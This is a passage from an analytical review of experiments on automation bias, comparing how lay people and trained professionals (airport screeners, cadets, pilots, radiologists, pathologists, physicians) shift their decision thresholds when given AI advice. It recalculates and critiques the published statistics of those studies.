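The fit is very close, but it does not show that the volunteers copied, because a small shift in everyone's threshold would produce similar numbers. For professionals, the two explanations call for different remedies. A unit could look for a few examiners who copy, but no single examiner would stand out if everyone's threshold moved slightly.

The results of a face-matching experiment by Ng (2024), *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, are harder to explain as participants copying the AI's labels. Ng analysed data from 100 British adults recruited through Prolific, who judged 40 pairs of faces. One group had no AI, another saw labels that were always right, and a third saw labels that were right 70% of the time. The third group's wrong labels were split equally between true matches and mismatches,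 so the errors did not favour either answer.

| Group | Sensitivity (d') | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| Labels always right | 0.84 | −0.18 |
| Labels right 70% of the time | 0.83 | −0.26 |

The group without AI already had a neutral threshold. Copying a neutral adviser or weighing its advice correctly would have kept the threshold near zero, but people with the less reliable labels became more inclined to say "match". If the effect is real, it is better evidence of an interface-induced bias than the word puzzles provide.

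The statistical support is weak, though. The overall difference between the groups only just reached significance (p = .049), and the shift in the group with perfect labels was not significant by itself. Oddly, perfect labels also did not improve sensitivity, even though copying just a few of them would have helped. Participants seem to have made little use of the labels while still becoming more inclined to say "match". Ng's result needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

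### Verdicts, scores and rare impostors

Howard and colleagues used equal numbers of matches and mismatches, as did Ng. At a border most travellers carry their own passport, so Mueller and colleagues made only 10% of their 160 pairs mismatches and told participants this. They also used a real face recognition system, which made no errors on these faces. Participants judged every pair twice, first alone and then with either the system's similarity score (54 people) or only its verdict (56 people).

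Both kinds of output improved sensitivity, but the verdict group leaned more strongly towards "match", even in judgements made before they saw the output for a pair. Their threshold for these unaided judgements fell quickly during the first 40 pairs and then stayed low, while the score group's fell much more gradually. Copying does not explain this drift, because people had not yet seen the verdict for the pair. An interface seems able to affect how people judge cases even when it is not showing them advice.

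The bias towards answering "match" may have come mainly from the large number of matching pairs rather than the verdicts, and the scores may have limited it. A further group of 111 people judged the same faces but were not told about a recognition system. Their threshold did not differ reliably from the verdict group's unaided threshold, but it was lower than the score group's. The groups came from separate experiments, without random assignment between them, so other differences could have contributed.

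Some lean towards "match" was justified in any case. When nine pairs in ten match and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is about −2.2 for a d' of 1 and −1.1 for a d' of 2. A border agency might still prefer a threshold nearer zero, because it would rather question some honest travellers than miss an impostor.

The scores also changed how people used the system. Participants who saw them changed their confidence less when a score was close to the system's cut-off than when it was far away. Participants who saw only a verdict changed their confidence by about the same amount for clear and doubtful pairs, because the display did not distinguish between them.

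Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found less benefit when they showed a similarity rating beside the verdict rather than in its place. In their test of 75 Prolific users, the rating raised overall performance by only about one percentage point. It made people more certain of their answers but no better at rejecting wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues suggest that seeing a score alone encourages people to evaluate it, while seeing it beside a verdict mostly makes the verdict more convincing.

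In another of their experiments, 94 university students saw predictions from a system that was right about 93% of the time. The screen described the system as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. These descriptions made no reliable difference to performance. The students did much worse when the prediction was wrong, whichever description they had seen.

The most informative experiment on thresholds varied the share of mismatches (50%, 10% or 5%) without telling the 78 participants. Overall performance did not change reliably, but the threshold was close to neutral when matches and mismatches were equally common and clearly liberal when mismatches were rare. Participants had picked up on the mix of cases and adjusted to it. Professionals presumably do the same over years of work, so a border officer may come to an experiment with a different threshold from a student's before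 the interface has any effect.

Kokje and colleagues also found that participants generally used a more liberal threshold when the system's prediction was wrong. This is weak evidence that the wrong predictions shifted the threshold, because the system made its mistakes on particular pairs, often ones with scores near its cut-off, so the right and wrong predictions were about different faces. The system was also wrong on only 14 of the 192 pairs that the students judged.

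### Searches in which nobody was the culprit

Police facial recognition searches differ from all these tasks because the user chooses from a list. Stewart and Kukucka simulated such searches in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), with 149 Prolific users in the United States acting as forensic examiners. In one task, participants compared a picture of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

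Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as most similar to the robber, with an average of 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 for the candidate with a score of 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84. But the scores did not affect whom people picked. Among the 110 who chose someone, 35% chose the candidate with the highest score, 32% chose the middle one and 34% chose the lowest.

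The ratings might have changed because the faces looked more alike to people who had seen a high score, or because participants used the score to help them answer a question about similarity. The even spread of choices fits the second explanation better, since a change in perceived similarity ought to have affected some of the choices.

A second task attached random biographical details to the candidates instead of scores. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51% picked the man described as having committed similar crimes, about twice the share who picked each of the other two. The details may have been more persuasive than the scores, but the men in the score task were all white and those in this task were all Black. Most participants were white, so the difficulty of judging faces of another race could also explain the difference between the tasks.

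About three-quarters of the participants in the score task named an innocent man. That error rate is worrying, but it can't show that the scores lowered the threshold, because every participant saw scores and there was no unaided group for comparison. There is also no hit rate, which is needed to calculate c and d', because no list contained the culprit.

### From lay people to professionals

Lay participants may represent some real users fairly well, because many government users of face recognition lack formal training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven government agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. However, these untrained users have far more practice with the systems than someone who completes two searches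 in an online study.

These experiments are a poorer guide to trained examiners, who differ from lay people in more than skill. Examiners may use the same system for years and learn where it fails. Their mistakes can also have serious consequences, while a Prolific participant loses nothing by making one. Kokje and colleagues cite studies of face matching without AI in which people made fewer errors when errors had negative consequences. Professionals might therefore scrutinise advice more closely than lay participants do, but an officer with a queue of travellers might scrutinise it less. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 lay participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, and the system's help improved their accuracy most when they had the least time.

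Differences in skill within lay samples offer a hint about experts. In Mueller and colleagues' verdict group, people who were more accurate alone closed a larger share of the gap between their own accuracy and a perfect score with the system's help (correlation 0.37). Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) report something similar in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. The average participant working with the system did worse than the system alone, but a relatively skilled subgroup did better than it.

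These results suggest that skilled people can benefit from advice rather than simply resist it. Mueller and colleagues' system was always right, so the best strategy was to follow it. A measure of "susceptibility" based on how often people changed their answers would have counted good use of the system as a weakness. Neither result shows whether skill protects the evidence threshold when the advice is wrong.

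Professionals could also look immune to an interface if the test is too easy for them. Before the time-pressure experiment, the same researchers ran a version with easier faces. The results pointed in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant despite a large sample, probably because the participants were already so accurate alone that the system had little room to change their answers.

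## Experiments that set trained people beside untrained people

Most studies that compare professionals with the public measure how often people follow advice, not how much their evidence threshold shifts. The clearest exception outside medicine and forensic science comes from airport security.

### Screeners and students at the X-ray machine

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, recruited 30 certified airport screeners, who had about a year and a half of experience on average, and 31 students with none. Everyone judged 265 greyscale X-ray images of cabin bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. They had up to 20 seconds per image to either clear the bag or mark the weapon and stop the bag. Half of the screeners and half of the students worked with an automated aid, which made four groups of 15 after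 the researchers excluded one student for poor performance.

The aid could put a red frame around a suspicious bag or around the suspicious object, and participants could change the setting or turn the aid off at any time. It was right on 75% of the images. It never cleared a bag with a weapon in it, but it sometimes flagged a harmless bag or framed the wrong object in a bag that contained a weapon. Participants knew only that it might fail.

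| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Bags with weapons stopped | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| Harmless bags stopped | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The first two rows are the published averages. The percentages are calculated from those averages and are approximate, because the conversion treats each group as one average person.

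With the aid, both groups needed less evidence to stop a bag. The threshold was 0.26 lower among screeners and 0.33 lower among students. (The paper's discussion states that people with the aid reported fewer targets, but its averages show the opposite.) If airport screeners shifted this much, they would stop about 8 more of every 100 bags with weapons and about 330 more of every 10,000 harmless ones. An airport would probably welcome that tradeoff. Both groups had also been cautious for a task where half the bags contained a weapon, so the shift was not obviously a mistake.

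The screeners were far more confident than the students, rating their ability to spot weapons at 7.5 out of 10 against the students' 4.4. Yet their threshold moved about four-fifths as far as the students' did, when it should have moved much less if self-confidence protected it.

Even that small difference may come from three of the 15 screeners in the aided group keeping the aid switched off throughout, rather than from resistance to it. If those three had thresholds at the unaided average, the other twelve must have shifted by about 0.33, the same as the students, to produce the group's average. Turning the aid off is a kind of protection, but an employer may not allow it.

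### Why "no significant interaction" does not mean "equal"

Chavaillaz and colleagues tested whether the aid changed the two groups' thresholds by different amounts, and found no significant interaction (p = .673). With only 15 people in each group, the shifts could still differ considerably. The published standard deviations, which are 0.19 and 0.32 for the screeners and 0.36 and 0.28 for the students, make it possible to work out by how much:

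difference between the shifts = 0.33 − 0.26 = 0.07

standard error = √[(0.19² + 0.32² + 0.36² + 0.28²) / 15] = 0.15

95% interval = −0.23 to 0.37

This interval is wide enough that the screeners could be almost fully protected or more susceptible than the students. At its upper end, the students' threshold moves by 0.37 more than the screeners', which is more than the students' entire measured shift. At its lower end, the screeners' threshold moves by 0.23 more than the students'.

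The evidence that screeners shift at all is stronger. Their shift of 0.26 has an interval of about 0.06 to 0.46, which excludes zero. The aid therefore probably affects certified screeners, but it could still affect them much less than it affects students. A study with similar variation would need about 100 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a screener shift half the size of the students'.

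The same caution applies to the paper's main finding, that the aid helped novices more than experts. Sensitivity was 0.34 higher with the aid among students (p = .003) and only 0.04 higher among screeners (p = .676), but the interaction narrowly missed significance (p = .060). The evidence from locating weapons is firmer. Students correctly marked 57% of weapons with the aid and 42% without it, while screeners marked 78% and 74%, and this interaction was significant (p = .009). The screeners also had less to gain, because guns and knives are fairly easy for them to spot.

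### Did the screeners follow the aid more?

Screeners followed the aid more often than novice students did, the reverse of what Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected. When the aid flagged a bag, screeners stopped it 76% of the time and students 58%. When it reported no target, screeners cleared the bag 96% of the time and students 88%. These figures exclude the three screeners who never used the aid.

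But skilled people will often agree with a good aid without following it, simply because both are right. If the aid's two kinds of error were equally common, as the paper's description suggests, 80% of the bags it flagged contained a weapon. A screener who ignored the aid would stop 76% of the bags with weapons and 6% of the harmless ones, and so would agree with 62% of the aid's flags. A student who ignored it would agree with 41%. The measured rates are higher by about 14 points for screeners and 17 for students, so the screeners' greater "compliance" seems to reflect their skill.

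The figures for cleared bags are even closer to what people would have done alone. Without the aid, screeners cleared about 94% of harmless bags and students about 89%. The aid's "no target" message barely changed these rates, although it was never wrong. A screener who had accepted every such message, and otherwise worked as before, would have stopped about three-quarters fewer harmless bags without missing any more weapons. Participants could not have known this, because nobody had told them that the aid never missed.

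This pattern also suggests that simple copying doesn't explain the lower thresholds. The aid flagged more than half the bags, so copying some of its answers could have lowered c. But people who copied it would also have cleared more of the bags that it cleared. The students didn't clear more of those bags, and the screeners cleared only slightly more. Both groups seem to have responded mainly to the flags.

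The most direct test of protection would be how often people stopped harmless bags that the aid had flagged. Chavaillaz and colleagues do not report this, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Screeners with the aid stopped about 9% of harmless bags but only 4% of those that the aid had cleared. If the aid flagged a quarter of the harmless bags, screeners must have stopped about 25% of those. The same calculation gives about 25% for students. Without the aid, the screeners would have stopped only 6% of harmless bags and the students 11%. The estimate is too crude to rank the groups, but it does not suggest that the screeners were better at rejecting the aid's false alarms.

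### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

A more recent comparison appears to favour trained people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

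Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

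The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
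| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |

Wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as civilians on either measure. The adjusted rates account for age, sex, practice accuracy, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

The figures for rejecting correct advice, which were nearly identical for the two groups, probably do not measure rejection. Kahn and colleagues took them to show that training had not made the cadets more willing to accept good advice, but they counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. Their analysis has 516 cadet rounds, about as many as the design would produce in total, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. About half of the 516, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of those as rejections. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, so in most of these rounds they would already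 have given the correct answer and had nothing to switch. Either group's true rate of rejecting correct advice could be quite different.

The civilians were also only 52% accurate in practice, when guessing would give 50%. Many of them may not have understood the task or may not have tried. Someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, so the cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice could come from being better at the task rather than from being more critical of AI.

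After adjusting for practice accuracy, Kahn and colleagues still found that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of the civilians' (95% interval roughly 19% to 81%). But practice accuracy was scored out of five, which is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it would remove only part of any effect of skill.

Counting mistakes this way may understate the gap between the groups, because the cadets had more correct answers to lose. If both groups had been as accurate in the test as in practice, the cadets would have given up about 11% of their correct answers and the civilians about 35%. The real figures are uncertain because the test was harder than the practice.

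The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of public experience with AI. The cadets attended an American academy and were 72% male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 43% male. The cadets were also students who had not yet served as officers, so the result is better evidence of how the army selects and educates cadets than of the effect of professional experience.

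Kahn and colleagues suggest that education about AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but this knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis included the other differences. In the full nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background switched answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A comparison of two groups can therefore show more or less switching among the better informed, depending on how much AI background each group has. Skill at the task had a modest effect in the same survey. Each extra correct practice answer went with about one percentage point less switching.

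The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the descriptions, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the result doesn't show that they could recognise bad advice.

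The experiment also did not measure the evidence threshold. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how often people answered "hostile" when the aircraft was friendly and when it was hostile, under each kind of advice.

### Professionals who discount advice

The best-known evidence outside medicine that experts discount advice comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). The study compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by July 2017. They then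 saw advice and could revise their answers. Some participants learned that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the advice itself was the same.

The professionals gave the advice significantly less weight than the public did. Members of the public also gave it more weight when it came from an "algorithm", while the professionals heavily discounted it from either source (a significant interaction, p = .025). Logg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which practising attorneys similarly gave less weight to advice about a verdict than law students did.

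The professionals also discounted advice on a set of questions that included some outside their field. Logg and colleagues had chosen the photograph and the Tesla question because they expected neither group to have expertise in them. If experts resist advice only because they have better evidence, they should have accepted it more readily on those two questions. A general habit of trusting their own judgement would explain the result better. Other differences between the groups might also explain it, since the professionals were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men.

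Logg and colleagues also report that this resistance hurt the professionals' accuracy. They measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The public was more accurate than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people.

This evidence about accuracy is thin because it depends on only three events. The advice was a 20% chance that Tesla would pass 80,000 cars, which it narrowly missed; a 54% chance that Britain would start its exit in time, which it did; and a 12% chance of cyber sanctions, which came two days before the deadline. The Brier scores for the three pieces of advice, where lower is better, were 0.08, 0.42 and 1.55, an average of 0.68. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.50. The advice may have been reasonable when the forecasters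 gave it, but on these events a person who adopted all of it would have done worse than someone who expressed no view. The evidence that professionals give advice less weight is much stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate.

We can learn little about the evidence threshold from this experiment, because people made numerical estimates and did not have to decide how much evidence was enough for a "yes".

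### Police, lawyers and judges

Some professionals take algorithmic advice more readily than they say they would. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2022 survey of 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including paralegals, lawyers and judges. Respondents expressed scepticism about algorithms in criminal justice, but they used an algorithm's advice more than that of their peers or an experienced judge when forecasting whether an offender would commit another crime. When deciding whether to issue a warrant after a facial recognition match, they relied on the algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants.

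The result was less favourable to algorithms in sentencing, where such tools were less familiar. Respondents gave an algorithm about as much weight as they gave a judge, but relied most on prosecutors or an experienced probation officer.

These findings do not contradict those of Logg and colleagues, because Kennedy and colleagues had no comparison group from the public. Lawyers may give all advice less weight than lay people do and still prefer an algorithm's advice to an eyewitness's. It is also hard to judge their willingness to use the algorithm's advice without knowing how much weight it deserved. Even so, the gap between what respondents said and did is another reason to doubt that general scepticism about AI offers much protection.

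*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, contains two figures that can't show whether judges defer to algorithms more than laboratory participants do, because they measure different things. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In another study, judges followed the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool 70% of the time, but that figure includes all the cases in which they would have made the same decision without the tool.

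The same review describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges may have been better at picking out the relevant parts of their additional information. Comparing judges with lay people would average these judges with colleagues who did worse than the algorithm, which could hide any protection that comes from real skill.

In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025) asked professionals (12 retired Dutch police officers) and lay people (180 online workers) to choose likely crime locations with help from the same AI system. Different versions of the system gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or a combination. The combined explanation made the officers trust the AI more but did not improve their decisions. None of the explanations led people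 to trust the AI appropriately, and participants often showed confirmation bias, favouring whatever fitted their existing view.

Retired officers are a sensible choice because they know the work and are easier to recruit than serving officers. But 12 are too few for a useful comparison. If six had accepted a wrong suggestion, the true acceptance rate among officers could plausibly be anything from about 21% to 79%.

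### Pilots, and the problem of familiar tasks

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes an experiment in which professional pilots chose an airport with different kinds of AI support or with none. In one scenario the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred, but traffic there made it a poor choice. Six of the eight pilots who saw the recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, even though commercial pilots train to handle failures and cross-check instruments. Only one of the eight pilots without AI did the same. In two groups given other versions of the AI support, four of eight and three of eight did.

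The difference between one and six was significant (p = .02). The recommendation may have raised the risk sixfold, but that estimate is very uncertain (95% interval about 1 to 39). The experiment is evidence that professional training does not make pilots immune to a recommendation, but it had no novices, so it cannot show whether training makes pilots less susceptible. Novices might have overlooked the traffic even without a recommendation, which would have left little room for the AI to worsen their performance.

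Nearly all of these comparisons are also hard to interpret because professionals usually do something close to their own job, while lay people do something unfamiliar for a small payment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was common in studies of online workers who had no stake in the task, and much weaker or absent when domain experts did a task from their own work. But two studies found it in people with domain knowledge, such as medical students, when the task was unlike anything they normally did.

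This could mean that expertise protects people only within their own field, or that people check advice more carefully when the task matters to them, whether or not they are experts. In the airport experiment, only the screeners were practising their profession, so skill and motivation may both contribute to any difference between them and the students. Paying students for accuracy would help to separate the two. Training some students to the screeners' level before introducing the aid would show whether skill itself changes how far the threshold moves.

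## Medical studies across levels of experience

When professionals and the public respond differently to AI, the difference may come from motivation. This is less likely in medical studies that compare doctors with different levels of experience, because a radiologist in the first year of practice and one in the twentieth do the same job and have similar reasons to take it seriously. But few of these studies show whether AI changed how much evidence the doctors required before making a judgment.

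### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, which let them decide when it would be wrong.

The radiologists rated each mammogram on a standard scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Categories 1 and 2 mean nothing looks suspicious, and the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 means a finding is probably benign and usually leads to an early follow-up, while categories 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* explains.

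The system suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms. These cases were meant to make it credible, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It then suggested the wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40 (30%). That error rate is high for a tool that radiologists are supposed to trust, but a much lower rate would have left too few wrong suggestions to analyse. The system also became much less reliable just after the radiologists had learned to rely on it.

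Dratsch and colleagues compared three levels of experience. The most experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average. The first two rows of the table show the published results, and the others show estimates explained below.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
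| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Estimated share of suggestions copied | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| Estimated accuracy without suggestions | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Estimated points lost to a wrong suggestion | 30 | 32 | 27 |

Wrong AI suggestions misled the very experienced radiologists clearly less often than their less experienced colleagues, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Dratsch told RSNA that it was surprising to find any effect on highly experienced radiologists.

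The fall from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones, because it compares mammograms that came with a right suggestion to mammograms that came with a wrong one. We can separate the two effects if we assume that each radiologist copied some of the suggestions and rated the other mammograms as if working alone, and that the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard. A copied rating is correct exactly when the suggestion is right. Under these assumptions, the gap between the first two rows is therefore the share of suggestions copied, and the radiologists' accuracy on the other mammograms is their accuracy without help.

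On these assumptions, the very experienced radiologists copied far fewer suggestions than the others, but wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by nearly as many percentage points, because they would have answered more cases correctly on their own. Correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 30 for the inexperienced group.

Copying the system was a reasonable policy for most of the radiologists. Anyone who copied every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. The published results imply an accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced group and 71% for the very experienced group, so only the last group did better than the system, and only slightly. The less experienced radiologists followed a lot of wrong advice partly because following advice was sensible for them, although they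 could not have known the system's error rate.

### Half the correct answers lost

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that measured unaided performance. It tested 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians on 21 photographs of children's eardrums. For each photograph, participants chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for acute infections, so overdiagnosis leads to unnecessary prescriptions.

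Participants saw each photograph for 30 seconds. They then judged the same photographs in a new order, this time with made-up AI probabilities for the three diagnoses. The right diagnosis had the highest probability for 18 photographs, and a wrong one did for the other three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, with gains in every group, but the results were very different for the three photographs with wrong advice.

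| | Students | Up to 5 years' practice | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Correct without AI | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Correct with wrong advice | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Points lost | 18 | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Published automation bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Hedman and colleagues calculated the ratio in the last row from cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. The ratio is roughly the number of correct answers that participants abandoned for each one they kept. It was below 1 for the most experienced physicians, so Hedman and colleagues concluded that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

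That conclusion is wrong. A ratio of 0.9 means that the most experienced physicians abandoned about 47% of their correct answers, while students abandoned about 58%. The most experienced physicians were still the most accurate group when the advice was wrong, which is protection in one sense, but their accuracy fell by more percentage points than any other group's.

Even the difference between 47% and 58% is uncertain. The most experienced group made only about 57 correct first judgements on these photographs, and the students about 77. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the 11-point difference would run from about −6 to 28 points. The three photographs were also unusually hard, and people sometimes change their minds for no clear reason when they see a difficult image again. Of the 455 wrong first answers on these photographs, 44 became right in the second round even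 though the AI was wrong.

The most experienced physicians also appeared to make better use of correct advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept about 0.7 wrong answers for each one they corrected, while students kept about 1.1. This result is harder to trust because the counts behind these ratios imply that participants were right 78% of the time after correct advice, but Hedman and colleagues report 83% elsewhere in the paper.

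Years of practice are also an imperfect measure of expertise. A physician may have worked for 15 years without looking carefully at many eardrums. Working alone, the most experienced group was only 69% accurate overall, compared with 64% for the students. The study may therefore understate how well specialists in ear disease could resist bias from the AI.

### How far pathologists moved

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, who were closer to being specialists. More than half had over 15 years of experience, and only two had less than five. Two weeks after their first round of tumour-cell estimates, they did a second round, this time with an AI system that was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

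Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. The expert had been right at first in 38 of these cases and wrong in 29. These changes therefore introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, even though the AI made the estimates more accurate on average.

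More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 and grouped experience into four levels: under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. Each step up in experience was associated with a drop in reliance of 0.06 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09). For a pathologist of average confidence, their model predicts a reliance of about 0.65 with under 5 years of experience and 0.47 with over 15.

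Some of this difference may reflect how consistent pathologists' estimates are rather than how well they resist AI. The measure divides the size of the change between a pathologist's two estimates by the sum of that change and the distance remaining between the second estimate and the AI's. It doesn't account for the direction of the change, so a pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 20% and then answers 40% has moved away from the AI but still scores 0.33. Pathologists whose estimates vary a lot from one fortnight to the next will therefore seem to rely on the AI, and less experienced pathologists may well vary more.

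Time pressure also mattered. With a ten-second countdown, the experts' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, about as much as one step down in experience. They abandoned no more correct judgements because of the AI than they did without the countdown, but when they did, their estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. An experienced pathologist in a hurry may therefore lose part of the advantage over a less experienced colleague who has time.

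The count of 38 overturned judgements combines overestimates and underestimates of the share of tumour cells, so it does not show whether the AI made pathologists more likely to say that a sample had enough. Overestimates are generally more serious, because the laboratory may then test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

### Four trainees and a striking percentage

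*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems to give much stronger evidence that expertise protects people. Clinicians reviewed records of real children, two with AI support and two without. The software underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and then suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training diagnosed correctly 67% of the time and trainees 0% of the time. When it was right, fully trained clinicians diagnosed correctly 56% of the time and trainees 69%. The interaction between training and the correctness of the advice was significant (p = .031).

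However, the 0% comes from very few decisions. The abstract gives 21 clinicians, who made 42 decisions with AI support and got 24 of them right. Only one set of counts fits these totals and the published percentages:

| | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Clinicians with completed training | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

All four trainees followed the wrong suggestion they were given, but four of the six trained clinicians did not. If both groups were equally likely to resist wrong advice, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The published interaction is significant partly because trained clinicians did worse with correct advice than with wrong advice, which is probably due to chance and shouldn't count as protection.

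The wrong suggestions also concerned only two children, so the result may depend on the details of their records. A trainee might have misjudged the same records without any AI.

A slider in the software lets clinicians set the level of certainty required before it labels a behaviour as a sign of autism. A stricter setting usually produces fewer labels and can change the suggested diagnosis. Clinicians can therefore adjust the software's evidence threshold as well as their own. This could help an expert examine a doubtful case, but it could also let someone move the slider until the suggested diagnosis matches their own.

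### Experts who reject good advice as well as bad

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then gave a final answer. They count 330 clinicians, though the four samples they describe add up to 314. The largest study tested 274 clinicians on videos of the bowel. The others tested 21 medical professionals on heart traces (ECGs), 12 radiologists on knee scans and seven orthopaedists on X-rays of the spine.

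Campagner and colleagues used the same kind of ratio as Hedman and colleagues. The first column below compares the correct answers people abandoned after wrong advice with those they kept. The second compares the mistakes people kept despite correct advice with those they corrected. Higher figures are worse in both columns. The ECG and knee-scan figures are for advice without an explanation.

| Task and group | Misled by wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
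|---|---|---|
| ECG: novices | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| ECG: experts | 0.13 | 3.80 |
| Knee scans: specialists | 0.10 | 3.54 |
| Knee scans: sub-specialists | 0.06 | 6.40 |
| Spine X-rays: residents | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Spine X-rays: specialists | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Spine X-rays: sub-specialists | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Bowel videos: trainees | 0.28 | 1.67 |
| Bowel videos: specialists | 0.20 | 1.97 |

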